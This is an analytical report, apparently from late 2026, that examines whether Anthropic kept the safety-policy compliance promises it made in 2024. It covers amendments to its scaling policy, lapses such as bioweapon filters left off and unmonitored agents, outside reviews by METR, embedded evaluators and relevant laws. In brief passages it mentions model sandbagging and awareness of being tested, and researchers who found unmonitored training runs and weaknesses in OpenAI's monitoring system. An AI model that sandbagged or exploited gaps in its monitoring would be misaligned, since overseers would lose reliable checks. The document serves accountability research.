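For OpenAI, the dates to compare are when staff first proposed dropping the promise to test fine-tuned models and when they planned o3's testing. If the proposal came first by several months, the one-day gap before the release means very little.

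## Whether the promised remedies were carried out, and who can check

When Anthropic disclosed its shortfalls in October 2024, it promised to track its compliance better, systematically track elicitation techniques that its tests had left out, and clarify ambiguous rules before they caused trouble. It has since clarified a good deal. Outsiders can see much less of what it has done about the other two, and some of what they can see is discouraging.

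### Clarifying the rules

Anthropic was slow to resolve ambiguities at first but has been quicker since the 2026 rewrite. Its staff disagreed about which employees the ASL-3 security standard covered, and the company settled the question only eight days before announcing that it had applied the standard. Readers later pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0, and Anthropic published new wording 37 days after that version took effect. It took three days to correct its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, to clarify that red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system.

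By July 2026 the company had amended version 3.0 four times.

| Version | In effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defined the AI research threshold more exactly; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the Trust |
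| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; revised the rules for reporting on single models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the research threshold; required Anthropic to disclose redactions; reduced the number of staff who must see unredacted Risk Reports |

Some of these clarifications also moved a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the higher weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" an expert-backed team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model has to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing the weapon to deploying it, but the weapon only has to be about as destructive as COVID-19. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing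 the other.

The July change made the research threshold harder to meet. Previously, a doubling in the pace of AI progress counted if the trend "could lead to" further acceleration. Now the trend must seem "likely to lead to" it, and the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize," which is plausible. But its second Risk Report describes its models as of 15 July, only a week after the new wording took effect. The report does cover the change in a separate section near the front.

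### No second compliance review

Anthropic does not appear to have published another review like the one in October 2024. Its log of policy updates contains no later list of shortfalls up to the end of May 2026. Since October 2024 it has also promised to commission a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year, so one was due in late 2025 and another this autumn. It doesn't seem to have published either, but the policy doesn't require it to, so the reviews may exist unpublished.

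Anthropic seems to have dropped a related promise. In October 2024 it said it would periodically publish information about internal reports of possible breaches. Under version 3.4 it "may" give public notice, but only of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

However, Anthropic has admitted lapses elsewhere that are more serious than a late round of tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August 2026 Risk Report. For eleven months, contractors had about 400,000 exchanges a day with Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

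Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 filters in May 2025 and published the admission on 14 August 2026. Any eleven-month gap between those dates must include February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report. It is less clear whether the gap broke the policy. Anthropic had committed to keeping such filters in place, but it allows exemptions for trusted users and might argue that contractors qualified. Either way, a good compliance-tracking system should have flagged the gap for review long before the eleventh month.

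Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several other lapses from the August document, including agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources. Three cybersecurity incidents also went unnoticed for some time. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The members also complained that Anthropic had withheld information they had requested.

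These admissions suggest that Anthropic was candid, since they were far more embarrassing than anything in the 2024 review, but also that it tracked its commitments poorly. They are scattered through risk assessments, and nobody has published a review of whether Anthropic kept each promise in its policy. Such a review could also settle smaller disputes. For example, gentic.news, a weak source, describes a controversy over whether Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview too late, after some outsiders already had the model. A reviewer with access to the release dates could probably answer that quickly.

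The promise about elicitation is the hardest to track. Anthropic has not published a log of missing techniques, and version 3.4 sets no standard for elicitation. The problem has also changed since 2024, when testers had forgotten to let a model reason step by step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has sections on whether models have hidden abilities, on "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly) and on models that recognize when someone is testing them. A checklist of techniques would not catch sandbagging. The best check is probably for someone else to test the model, as METR did before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

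### The staff reporting policy

In May 2024 Anthropic said employees could report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it didn't publish the procedures. It has since published them. It released a revised version internally in February 2026 and publicly on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might breach the policy.

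The original arrangement had a weakness, because the officer who received complaints was also responsible for carrying out the policy. Employees can now choose among several recipients, at least one of them an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements will not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

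AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. However, research partners and outside evaluators also seem to be able to use the channel. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool.

Outsiders can now read the reporting rules, which they couldn't in 2024, but without even a yearly count of reports they can't tell whether anyone has used them. If there were no reports, that might mean that Anthropic had kept its promises or that its staff didn't trust the reporting channel.

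### The promises of 2026

Anthropic has kept to its schedule for Risk Reports so far. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, less than six months after version 3.0 took effect. In the second report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

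It has also graded its roadmap goals in public. By 19 October 2026 it had closed five areas of work:

- **Security research:** it launched two projects on time, then postponed a deadline from 15 May to 30 September, ten days before it fell due. It says it "broadly achieved" the aims, though it did little on physical security.
- **Data retention:** it finished an internal report three days early, then decided not to set a follow-up goal.
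- **Proposals for policymakers:** these were due by 1 July, and it recorded them as done on 8 July.
- **Red-teaming:** it finished almost three months early.
- **Claude's Constitution,** the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave: this goal was due by 1 October. Anthropic retired it on 19 October with some of the work undone.

Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the outsiders in its bug bounty program on eight questions and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 contests. The system won 23 and tied one, and it took one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. The result is impressive, but Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself and has so far published only a paragraph about it.

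The Constitution goal went less well. Anthropic had promised to check a representative sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews hadn't already caught, and stopped running it routinely. The check may have been redundant or weak. It was designed to catch only egregious conflicts that Claude itself could detect. The company also admitted that it had not tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it intended.

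This is a decent record for eight months. It is much easier to follow than the old one because Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows each goal's original wording and target date beside the company's verdict. If Anthropic had kept such a page in 2024, readers would have noticed the missing list of security measures at once. But the company still chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them, which GovAI described in March as Anthropic "grading its own homework."

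The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have outsiders do some of the assessment by ordering external reviews, although these may be private. It doesn't appear to have used this power yet.

### Outside reviewers

METR has done most of the published outside reviews. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised draft that Anthropic sent during the review. In May it published its critical review of the first Risk Report's section on automated research.

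Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Its voluntary reviews go well beyond that minimum, and Anthropic could end them without breaking the policy.

The reviews also cover only part of each report. METR examined one section of the first Risk Report and two of the second. Its *Updates* page lists no review of the sections on biological and chemical weapons, the area in which Anthropic had left its filters off. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out, by which time the models they described were more than three months old.

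The conditions for outside review have improved, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the review, but did neither. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR saw extensive non-public data and was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold."

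This second review gives the clearest example of what an outsider can add. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2," which is the figure in the policy's test for dramatic acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two." Nobody can measure such a speedup to within 2 percent. The public wording was not false, and Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but people who read only the public report would have been more confident than the company was that the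 speedup was below two.

Readers still have to trust METR for much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers, which may be right. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers who disagree with its conclusions have little evidence to check them against.

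### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced a more ambitious arrangement on 15 October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that the company can't veto publication.

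In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that it is not. Gyges wrote that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and works out of a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees. METR discloses these ties, but an accountant with similar ones might have to decline an audit. Gyges also objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

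METR has twice published judgments that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which answers part of this criticism. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous but can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing it, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

The consulting firm Accenture will also embed evaluators, which raises a different worry because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

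OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for such access in September because outsiders had mostly tested models just before release. Those tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

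Outside researchers have already confirmed one of OpenAI's admissions. In August, the company said it wasn't monitoring all of its training runs. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, then spent three weeks attacking its monitoring system. They reported that reinforcement learning runs were unmonitored when they began their work, and they also found several new weaknesses in the system.

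### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may not make materially false statements about their compliance, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. In the European Union, companies that have signed the Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office their framework and a safety report on each covered model. They must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed the framework. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where doing so helps reduce the risk.

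Under these rules, a company can no longer lawfully drop a major rule from its legal framework without explaining why. But the laws may not cover the promises that readers care about most. Anthropic still calls the RSP voluntary and meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also meets its duties through a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework. If Anthropic missed a roadmap goal or skipped its annual compliance review, it would break the law only if the Frontier Compliance Framework contained the same promise. Regulators also receive information that the public doesn't. GovAI notes that SB 53 requires companies to send the state quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

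### What still rests on Anthropic's word

Two years later, outsiders still can't confirm much of the October 2024 review. Most importantly, nobody outside the company has checked whether there were only four shortfalls. Outsiders also have only the company's word that one round of tests finished three days late and that no other round did. They don't know which tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, or which domain's tests weren't designed around the safety buffer. The Capability Report that is supposed to disclose the missing techniques remains internal, as does whatever the Responsible Scaling Officer told the board each quarter.

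Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as people who can verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic could show METR's team the 2024 Capability Report and the quarterly reports to the board, and let the team publish whether the four shortfalls Anthropic admitted match what the company knew at the time. The models involved are long obsolete, so keeping these records private now protects little.
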